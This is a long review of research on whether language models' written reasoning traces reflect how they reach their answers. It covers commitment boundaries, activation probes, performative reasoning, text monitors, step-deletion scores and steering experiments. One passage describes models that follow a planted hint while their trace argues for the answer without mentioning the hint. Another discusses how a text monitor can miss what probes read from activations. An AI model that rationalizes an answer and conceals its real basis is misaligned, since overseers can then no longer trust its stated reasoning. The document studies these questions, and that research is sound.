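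Reflection markers are a poor guide to whether a sentence comes before or after the boundary. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" appeared among the first three words of a sentence about equally often on both sides, and no marker shifted in the same direction in all three models. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-14B. A count of "wait" over a whole trace therefore combines sentences written while the answer was still changing with sentences written after it had settled.

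Checks after the boundary leave the answer unchanged almost by definition, because researchers can place the boundary only once they have the whole trace. If a late check overturned a confident wrong answer, the final answer would first appear at that check, and the boundary would normally fall there or later. The amount of text after the boundary is a more informative result.

### Which traces the study kept

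Scalena and colleagues dropped all traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and all traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Both rules make sense for a study of how reasoning produces an answer, but they limit what the results show about traces in general.

If a model can answer a question immediately, its whole trace comes after the answer is available. Leaving out those traces probably makes models look less wasteful than they are in ordinary use, where many questions are easy. Gemma's 13% to 23% applies only to problems where the reasoning made a difference.

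The second rule guarantees that confidence rises somewhere in every trace, but not that it rises suddenly, since a hundred sentences could each add 0.005. The abruptness of the jump is therefore a real finding. But the rule also excludes traces in which confidence stays low to the end, and these are the least likely to have a clear boundary.

Taken literally, the second rule also removes most traces that end in a wrong answer, because it requires confidence in the correct answer to rise. Nearly every check after the boundary would then be of a right answer, so e would be close to zero and even a perfect checker would have almost nothing to correct. Some wrong traces may have remained, since full traces reached only 80% accuracy on MATH-500 in the paper's test of early stopping.

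The researchers also discarded traces in which different answers began with the same token. Step confidence is computed from only the first token of an answer, so it cannot distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". This filter removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's traces on the AIME, so Gemma's result there is based on fewer than half of them.

### Changing the numbers on either side

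Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME to test whether the text before and after the boundary matters equally. They picked a percentage of the numbers at random, raised or lowered each by 1 to 5, and forced the model to give a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
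| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. But their comparison is uneven. When they corrupted the text before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had only the damaged part, whereas when they corrupted the later text, they left the whole derivation intact. A fairer test would damage the early numbers and keep the rest of the trace. The rest often restates the answer, so more answers would probably stay the same.

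The model does also use the later text. When half of the later numbers were changed, 28% of the answers changed too, although the trace still contained everything needed to reach the original answer. The later text seems redundant, in that the model can reach the same answer without it, but errors in it can still change the answer. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have uses that forced answering cannot detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

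### Answers that form during writing

Arithmetic is a clear counterexample to the idea that models generally compute their answer early and that the later text contributes nothing to it, which the large amount of text after the boundary might suggest. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models small sets of equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out each step.

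The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to identify the value of each variable at every point. Before the trace began, the best probes identified A correctly only 18% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. During the trace, their accuracy rose above 93% for every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could identify the value of B first and the value of A later, each shortly before it appeared in the text.

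A probe can miss information that the activations hold in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also ran a model on two problems with different answers and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at the later steps of the trace often made the model give the other problem's answer, while copying them at the problem statement had little effect. The answer therefore depended on computation done during the writing. This supports the view that a trace works as a scratchpad, but it doesn't show that checks contribute to that computation, because these traces follow a prescribed format and contain no written checks.

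On the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, the forced answers of gpt-oss-20b kept changing through much of the trace. Of 187 traces that Scalena and colleagues compared, 166 passed through at least two mid-guesses. The median length rose from 1,126 tokens for traces with one mid-guess to 7,034 for those with four. A classifier meant to stop the model once it had settled on an answer saved 35% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond but only 6% on these puzzles, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. The small saving suggests that the model often settled late, although a classifier that was slow to react would have saved little even if the model had settled early.

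Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models puzzles with several correct solutions and kept them from reasoning in writing first. The models had to start their answer at once and finish it within 48 tokens. The share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The short limit and the imposed opening may account for part of that drop, but such large losses would be surprising if the models already had a solution before they began to write.

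## Reading the model's answer from its activations

Forced answering interrupts a trace, and the model can do some of the remaining work while it produces the answer. Probes avoid the interruption because they use activations that the model computes anyway as it writes. In 2026, several groups used probes to test whether a model's answer is already settled when it writes "wait, let me reconsider".

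### How a probe learns to read an answer

To train a probe on multiple-choice questions, researchers let the model write thousands of traces and save its activations at every token. They label each trace with the letter the model eventually chose, right or wrong. They then adjust the probe's weights until it predicts those letters from the activations. If the probe does much better than guessing on new questions, the activations contain information about the model's answer.

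The simplest kind, a linear probe, reads one token at a time. It turns the activations h_t at token t into a score for each option k, using learned weights w_k and b_k:

s_k = w_k · h_t + b_k

An attention probe reads every token up to t. In its simplest form, it gives each token i a weight a_i, averages the activations according to those weights, and scores the average:

a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

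s_k = w_k · Σ_i a_i h_i + b_k

Both sums run over all the tokens so far. Training also sets the vector q, so that tokens with useful information get high weights.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes and attention probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to four-option exam questions. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best attention probe was right 87.98% of the time. They attribute the difference to information about the answer being present only at certain tokens. A linear probe reads only the current token, so it usually misses that information.

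The linear probe's failure therefore did not mean the information was absent. Even the attention probe scored only about 25% when the researchers trained it with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how much the weights change at each step.

When a probe succeeds, the opposite worry is that it worked out the answer itself. For example, it could combine separate signs that A, C and D are wrong before the model has combined them. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. This control doesn't settle the matter, because any probe trained on random labels would do no better than guessing on new questions, however much computation it can do.

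### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace: the attention probe, forced answering and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and predicted which letter the model would choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. It was instructed not to solve the question itself.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), an open model from OpenAI. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

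Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference between the probe and the monitor as a performativity rate. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace, then average the difference between the two slopes. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 5% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.90, so the rate is 0.80. A rate near zero means the text and the activations become more informative at about the same pace.

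| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The probe may partly explain the smaller contrast, because the team trained it only on MMLU-Redux and it predicted just 50.74% of GPT-OSS's answers on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives a similar result.

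The rate also depends on how readily the monitor gives an answer. Under its instructions, a review of the options counted as neutral, so it would answer "N/A" while a model that leaned strongly toward B was still going through all four options. The rate compares slopes, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

One R1 trace shows what the researchers mean by performative reasoning. The model was answering a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, and that probability did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

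Model size seems to matter in the same way as question difficulty. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test on distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probe was accurate almost at once for R1 itself, but for the smallest model it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory, which would keep the small model's text closer to its internal state. The evidence for a steady trend with size is weak, however, because accuracy differed little between the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and most layers' probes failed at the two larger sizes, perhaps because training was unstable.

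The probes can also be used to shorten reasoning. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's choice as the answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept accuracy at 97% of its original level. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Do "aha" moments mark a change of mind?

Boppana and colleagues write in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The New World Order trace might suggest nearly the opposite, that written reconsideration is mostly for show. The paper's detailed results support a weaker claim than the one in its abstract.

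Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled three kinds of "inflection point" in the traces: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. The researchers called a trace high-confidence if the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 qualified.

| Inflection points per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
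| DeepSeek-R1: realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1: backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1: all | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS: all | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as frequent in the less confident traces, which is far from "almost exclusively". R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step. If all these rates are averages over steps, traces in which the probe was confident throughout contributed roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and about 10% of GPT-OSS's.

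The table also doesn't compare traces that contain large shifts with traces that don't. A trace in which the probe's confidence rises gradually from 60% to 80% falls into the "other" group. Difficulty could also explain the result, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and make the model write more hesitantly, even if no particular "wait" accompanies a change of answer.

Boppana and colleagues tested for that closer link by checking for inflection points in the ten steps after a shift, which they defined as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between two steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in windows without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of windows without a shift, but the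 trend reversed on GPQA-Diamond. In some comparisons, the inflection point came before the shift. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and inflection points.

Individual traces can still show a real correction. When asked about the output of a print statement in Python 3, R1 first reasoned as if the question concerned Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the Python 2 answer. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. This looks like a real correction, and a count of inflection points would rightly include it.

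These results are compatible with those of Scalena and colleagues, who found markers such as "wait" and "but" about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. Boppana and colleagues compared different traces, whereas Scalena and colleagues compared two parts of the same trace. If a model opens 2% of its sentences with "wait" on easy questions and 4% on hard ones, the rate can differ twofold between questions and still be the same before and after the answer settles in each trace. Scalena and colleagues also left out questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which probably removed most of the traces that Boppana and colleagues would call high-confidence.

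Training is one reason to expect a model to write some markers however confident it is. Kou and colleagues trace "wait" mainly to the text that models learn from. They also say one training recipe made the word a "more liberal alarm", which suggests that the model began writing it on weaker grounds. A high count may therefore be modest evidence that a question was hard for the model, but it doesn't show whether the model changed its answer or where in the trace it did so.

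### A step-by-step measure and its problems

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, try to classify every step. They studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. This method applies the model's final output layer to activations from earlier layers to get a probability for each possible next token. They counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

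The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", at which the probability hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text the model writes after committing to an answer.

The measure does not fit that interpretation well, because it tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model goes on to give. If the model is going to answer incorrectly, the correct answer may stay improbable and never appear in the text, which counts as perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 8B has an agreement of 0.779 on GPQA-Diamond, although it got none of 40 questions right in one of the paper's tests.

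The definition of a confabulated step is also too loose. It requires only a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, so a step can qualify even if the model hasn't committed to an answer. For example, if the text mentions the correct option while listing all the choices, and that option's probability stays at 0.01, the next steps can count as confabulated. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the measure did not show commitment at least two steps before the text gave the answer. Many of these steps may therefore not have been written after an early decision.

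Li and colleagues addressed the objection that some of these steps might be real checks by examining 1,704 of them, and found that the committed answer never changed. But they had selected steps at which the probability barely moved, so a change of answer was nearly impossible. A sound check of a correct result would also leave the answer unchanged.

Their interventions are more informative. Replacing the text of steps whose only mismatch category was "confabulated" left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these confabulated steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. These results suggest that the answer depends less on text in this category, even if the category's name is too strong.

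The team also removed the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer token. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 cases. But some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may be general damage.

Li and colleagues also report that written reasoning helps most where agreement is lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. Without ProsQA, a benchmark of graph-planning puzzles, the correlation is +0.09, so the finding depends on one kind of task.

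### Reasoning toward a hint

A trace can also misrepresent why a model chose its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors A. They call the reasoning motivated if the model answers C without the hint and A with it, and aligned if it answers A both times. The two kinds of trace can look alike, because a motivated trace may argue for A without mentioning the expert.

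The researchers discarded traces that mentioned the hint and trained nonlinear probes to tell the two cases apart. A probe that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano. The difference was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano might do better. Even so, the activations evidently contain information that is hard to get from the text.

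It is less clear what the early probe detects. The hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway when reasoning is aligned and conflicts with it when reasoning is motivated, so a probe could separate the cases by detecting this conflict, without detecting any plan to rationalize. A harder test measured how well the early probe separated motivated cases from all others, including those in which the model resisted the hint. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random motivated case above a random other one, was between 65% and 82%, where guessing gives 50%. That is useful for flagging suspicious traces but well short of reading a settled decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behavior.

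They also trained probes to recover which option the hint had favored. For Qwen on one set of questions, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell almost to chance in the middle, and returned to 95% near the end. The model could still attend to the hint in the prompt throughout, but the activations at tokens in the middle did not carry it in a form the probe could read, much as R1's answer was missing from most single tokens.

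### Using a probe to train a model

If a probe can detect performative text, developers might use it to discourage such text. Parekh and Goyal (2026) do this in *Drop the Act* with a method called ProFIL. They first apply forced answering after every step of some example traces and label every step after the first correct forced answer as "theater". They then train an attention probe to recognize these steps from the activations of the base model, which is the model before the new training.

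During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. The probe estimates for every step the probability that it is theater, and the average over the trace, p̄, decides whether the attempt keeps its reward r:

new reward = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 elsewhere. A correct answer followed by too much theater earns nothing. The table compares ProFIL with ordinary reinforcement learning. The theater rate is the share of traces that the probe flags at a strict cutoff or, for tool use, the average share of planning blocks it flags.

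| Task | Theater rate | Accuracy | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal describe this as a reduction of 11% to 100%. But the 100% reduction on GSM8K was from three flagged traces out of 500 to none, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux was from eight to four. Only the programming result is both large and clear, and accuracy on programming fell slightly in the final test. The paper's headline figures show accuracy rising from 30% to 37%, but those are the best scores each model reached during training.

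Shorter traces alone don't explain the drop in programming theater. A model trained with a length penalty wrote the shortest traces but had a theater rate of 37.4%. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge without access to the probe's scores, rated 49% of traces as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. However, a second judge compared pairs of programming traces and rated the one from ordinary training as more padded only 57% of the time.

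A lower score is evidence that the text changed, but none of this shows that the model's computation changed. To score a trace, the software feeds its text into a separate, frozen copy of the base model and applies the probe to that copy's activations, not to those of the model in training. Two models that wrote the same trace for the same problem would therefore get the same score, even if they produced it in entirely different ways.

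In ordinary training, 72% of high-theater programming traces restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution". After ProFIL, none of the 131 traces did. The model may have learned little more than skipping the second write-up.

Parekh and Goyal also trained a new probe on the updated model, and the theater rate fell similarly, from 29.0% to 6.9%. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the frozen copy. But the activations still come from a model processing less repetitive text, so the new probe cannot distinguish a change in computation from a change in wording. A better test would give the old and new models identical text and compare their activations, or how early each can give the right answer.

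The link between theater and accuracy in programming traces is partly circular. A step can count as theater only after a correct forced answer, so traces that never reach the right answer have none by definition. Traces with the most theater were correct 33% of the time and those with the least 9%, which Parekh and Goyal take as a sign that the model performs confidence once it has the solution.

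The same definition may affect checking. Parekh and Goyal point out that ProFIL does not penalize correcting a mistake, because the correction comes before the first correct answer. It does penalize checks that confirm a correct answer. A model has no answer key, so it cannot check only wrong results, and penalizing these confirmations might also weaken the checking that catches errors. The small loss of accuracy in programming fits this explanation, but it amounts to about four problems and could be chance.

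### Decodable answers and answers in use

All these studies face the objection that a probe can read an answer the model is not using. A forecaster could predict from the morning's air pressure that someone will carry an umbrella before that person has looked outside. Similarly, activations may contain information that predicts the final answer before the model has selected it. On easy questions, for example, a probe might detect which option best fits the facts and so predict the answer of any model that usually gets such questions right.

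*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests a specific version of the objection. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that appears to detect a decision might only be detecting the next word. For example, if a trace reads "It can't be Ben, because Ben was away", a probe applied just before the first "Ben" could identify Ben as the answer even though the model is ruling him out.

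One experiment used puzzles with several candidate answers and stopped just before the model first named a wrong one, when it had not yet named the right one. Two probes, trained on the activations at that point, predicted the next candidate the model would name and its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was 96.6% accurate, against 23.4% by chance, while the probe for the final answer was only 22.1% accurate, against 18.6% by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Accuracy for the final answer rose sharply only just before the model wrote it, from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

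Han and colleagues' own counterexample shows that this does not explain away the findings of *Reasoning Theater*. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. The model's final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was not just detecting which option was right.

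The two results can both be true, because an answer may be readable early on a familiar exam question while a probe placed just before a name in a puzzle mostly detects the name. The experiments differ in model, task, probe position and probe type, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some probes did not train properly. Han and colleagues add that even the strong result on exam questions does not show when the model committed to its answer.

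*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. The model was asked directly for the answer at successive points in a trace, and counted as committed only once its answer was correct and stayed correct at every later point. It usually committed near the end, although probes could read information about carried digits much earlier. Similarly, in the Python trace, the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that the model later abandoned.

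The strongest reply is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning began, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference as a direction:

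w = μ_yes − μ_no

This direction predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. It did worse on logical deduction, where the written reasoning helped most. Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote flipped answers more often than equally large changes in random directions. In one example, a model steered toward "yes" invented the premise that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball and reasoned from it to the answer.

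*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar result, in which other researchers decoded a model's decision about whether to call a software tool before it wrote anything, then flipped that decision. Such experiments show that the direction can affect the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to decide in advance, because Cox and colleagues kept adding w until the model had written its answer. Adding w may have changed the final "yes" or "no" rather than an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested, so the result may not hold for the models whose checks and hesitations researchers count.

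Han and colleagues found a case in which changing the activations had only a local effect. They took the activations from just before one candidate's name and inserted them just before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. They also tried to steer the answer itself, but this changed none of 400 answers, so it provides no evidence either way.

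A model may change its answer even if it formed that answer before writing its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they substituted reasoning that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms, the task on which written reasoning had helped least, even though the models could answer those questions without it.

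## Altering and deleting steps to find the load-bearing ones

Cox and colleagues found that replacing a model's whole trace can change its answer, but this doesn't show which sentences matter. Researchers alter or delete one step at a time to find out whether a particular check or change of approach affects the answer. A step is load-bearing if changing or removing it affects the model's answer or its confidence in it, and decorative if it looks like reasoning but has almost no measured effect.

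### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the True-Thinking Score, and a 2026 revision applies it to newer models. The researchers treat each sentence as a step. To score a step, they use forced answering just after it and record the probability of y\*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. They then add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in the step and record the probability again. They take both measurements with the earlier steps intact, then repeat them with the numbers in those earlier steps altered.

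If C stands for the earlier steps and s for the step, and C′ and s′ are their altered versions, then

necessity = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Necessity is high if the model's answer depends on the step even when everything before it is sound. Sufficiency is high if the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. The formula uses absolute values because a step that pushes the model away from y\* also has an effect.

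In a LessWrong post about the first version, Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain why they measure both. Some steps work like a logical "and". If a solution adds up several cases, for example, altering any one of them changes the answer. A check works more like an "or", because the derivation and the check can each establish the answer alone.

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls fill 18 boxes of 6. It writes, "10 boxes hold 60 and 8 boxes hold 48, which makes 108." Then it writes, "Check: 20 boxes would hold 120, and 2 boxes fewer is 108."

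| Derivation | Check | Confidence in 108 |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0.98 |
| intact | altered | 0.97 |
| altered | intact | 0.60 |
| altered | altered | 0.10 |

Necessity is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.50, so the score, their average, is 0.255. When the derivation contains errors, the intact check raises confidence in the right answer from 0.10 to 0.60. An experimenter who only deleted the check would miss this effect because the answer would still be 108, and might conclude that the check was unnecessary.

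Sufficiency therefore comes close to testing the checking claim, that a check could have corrected the answer if the earlier result had been wrong, but it falls short because the model wrote the check before anyone planted the errors. A high value means that the model uses a correct check when it has one. It doesn't show whether the model would have written a correct check after making its own mistake.

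### Most steps score close to zero

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super, which has 120 billion. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

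The scores are also heavily skewed. On AIME problems, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's steps averaged around 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Steps with high and low scores alternated within the same trace, so a reader could not find all the important steps by skipping to one part of it.

According to Zhao and colleagues' post, about 12% of the self-verification steps from the distilled Qwen model and 21% of those from a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. Most written checks therefore had at least some measurable effect. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which might suggest that "aha moments" are usually fake.

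One printed example of a decorative check is also flawed. Nemotron3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were altered too. But the answer contains no number, so the altered derivation still ends in "cot x" and the model could copy the answer from there. The example therefore doesn't show what the check would do if the derivation were really wrong.

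### What a low score can mean

An essential step can score near zero because it comes early in the trace. The software cuts the trace right after the step, so the model has to answer without any of the later steps that build on it. Suppose the second of forty sentences states the right equation for a hard problem. After two sentences, the model has almost no chance of giving the final answer, whether the equation is intact or altered, so the score is close to zero. This may explain part of the skew on AIME problems, and it fits the finding that later steps score higher on average.

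The pattern reverses when the model has to continue reasoning from the altered step: early steps then matter more than late ones. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue writing. Errors a quarter of the way through the trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through.

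Changing numbers also doesn't work for steps that contain none, so Zhao and colleagues delete those steps instead. Deletion is a gentler intervention, because the model can often supply a missing sentence but may follow a false one. Many changes of approach, such as "Let me try a different substitution", contain no numbers, so the score is probably least reliable for some of the features that researchers most like to count. For commonsense questions, the team had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of each step. Researchers could do the same for the wording of mathematical steps.

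Finally, the cutoff of 0.005 is arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations of steps in different score ranges with those of steps that scored zero. Steps below 0.03 were hard to distinguish from zero-scoring steps by this test, and above that level the difference grew fairly steadily. A cutoff of 0.03 would classify many more steps as decorative. The steady increase also gives little reason to divide steps into two kinds. The percentages for Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron are useful for comparing models under one rule, but they don't measure how much of a trace is fake.

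### Pruning and steering

If low-scoring steps contribute little, a model should be able to answer without them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and asking it to answer from the rest. Accuracy on MATH stayed close to its original level when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. The score therefore predicts which steps the model can do without when it answers, though the model may have needed those steps to write the ones that remained.

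Training a model on shortened traces partly addresses this objection. The team fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano on 300 traces from which they had removed half the steps. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and traces shrank from 349 tokens to 279. The paper describes the MATH result as a 66% reduction in length, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the reduction was one third. These traces are short for a reasoning model, and shortening longer ones on harder problems might reduce accuracy.

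In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of the text. They computed a direction much as Cox and colleagues did, but from steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored zero. Adding this direction to a step's activations should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model use it less.

They first applied the direction to altered steps that the model had ignored. If a correct answer then became wrong, the model had presumably begun to follow the error. For the distilled Qwen model on AMC problems, answers changed this way in 55.0% of cases at the best layer, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. The reverse test gave less clear results. Subtracting the direction from altered steps that had misled the model restored the right answer in 55.7% of cases, but a random direction did so in 26.9%. For a distilled Llama model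 on MATH, the figures were 54.2% and 47.9%, so almost any disturbance seemed to restore the answer.

The team then altered the steps before a correct written check and selected cases in which the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check's activations recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. The check's wording was the same with and without steering, so the count would be one either way, although the model used the check only in some runs.

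This is good evidence that whether a model uses a check depends on its activations as well as on the text, but 51% probably overstates how specific the effect is. That figure comes from the best layer, and accuracy without steering was zero because the researchers had selected only failures. In the reverse test, random directions corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark.

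Jia and Mu had much less success with steering. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to predict whether the model would follow a planted error, and added the probe's direction to the activations during generation. This did not reliably change the model's behavior over 11,556 attempts. Combining eight directions changed its behavior in 14 of 57 cases where it had followed the error. The two groups steered different models in different ways, so the results don't contradict each other, but the effect Zhao and colleagues found may not be general.

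### Deleting one sentence at a time

The True-Thinking Score requires answer probabilities, which companies do not always provide. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use a simpler test that needs only the model's replies. They ask for step-by-step reasoning, delete one sentence, show the model the remaining sentences and ask for the answer again. The necessity rate is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence alone, and the sufficiency rate is the share of sentences that produce the original answer.

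They applied the test to 16 models on up to six tasks and compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. From this they distinguish three modes:

| Mode | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Necessity rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | over 20 points | over 20% | MiniMax-M2.5 on movie reviews (+69 points, 37%) |
| Scaffolding | over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K (+94 points, 1%) |
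| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | GPT-OSS-120B on movie reviews (+6 points, 0.3%) |

Scaffolding is the most useful idea here because it describes a model that needs to write something but doesn't depend on any one sentence. Decoration is text that neither raises accuracy nor contains necessary sentences.

The rates varied widely between models. When the models classified movie reviews as positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity rate of 88.3% and a sufficiency rate of 1.6%, while GPT-5.4 had rates of 0.1% and 98.2%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that steps matter because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

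### Could the procedure produce these extremes?

The figures for GPT-5.4 may be weak evidence about its reasoning, because every follow-up prompt includes the review again. A capable model can classify "very, very slow" as negative whichever sentences of its reasoning the experimenter deletes. It can also do this when given only one of those sentences, so that sentence counts as sufficient. Jia and Mu object to re-prompting because the model can work out the answer afresh from the question.

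The figures for o4-mini are strange in the other direction. There are only two possible answers, so even guessing without the review, which is still in the prompt, would reproduce the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% would mean that o4-mini almost always reversed its judgment when shown a single sentence of its own reasoning. Just shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time.

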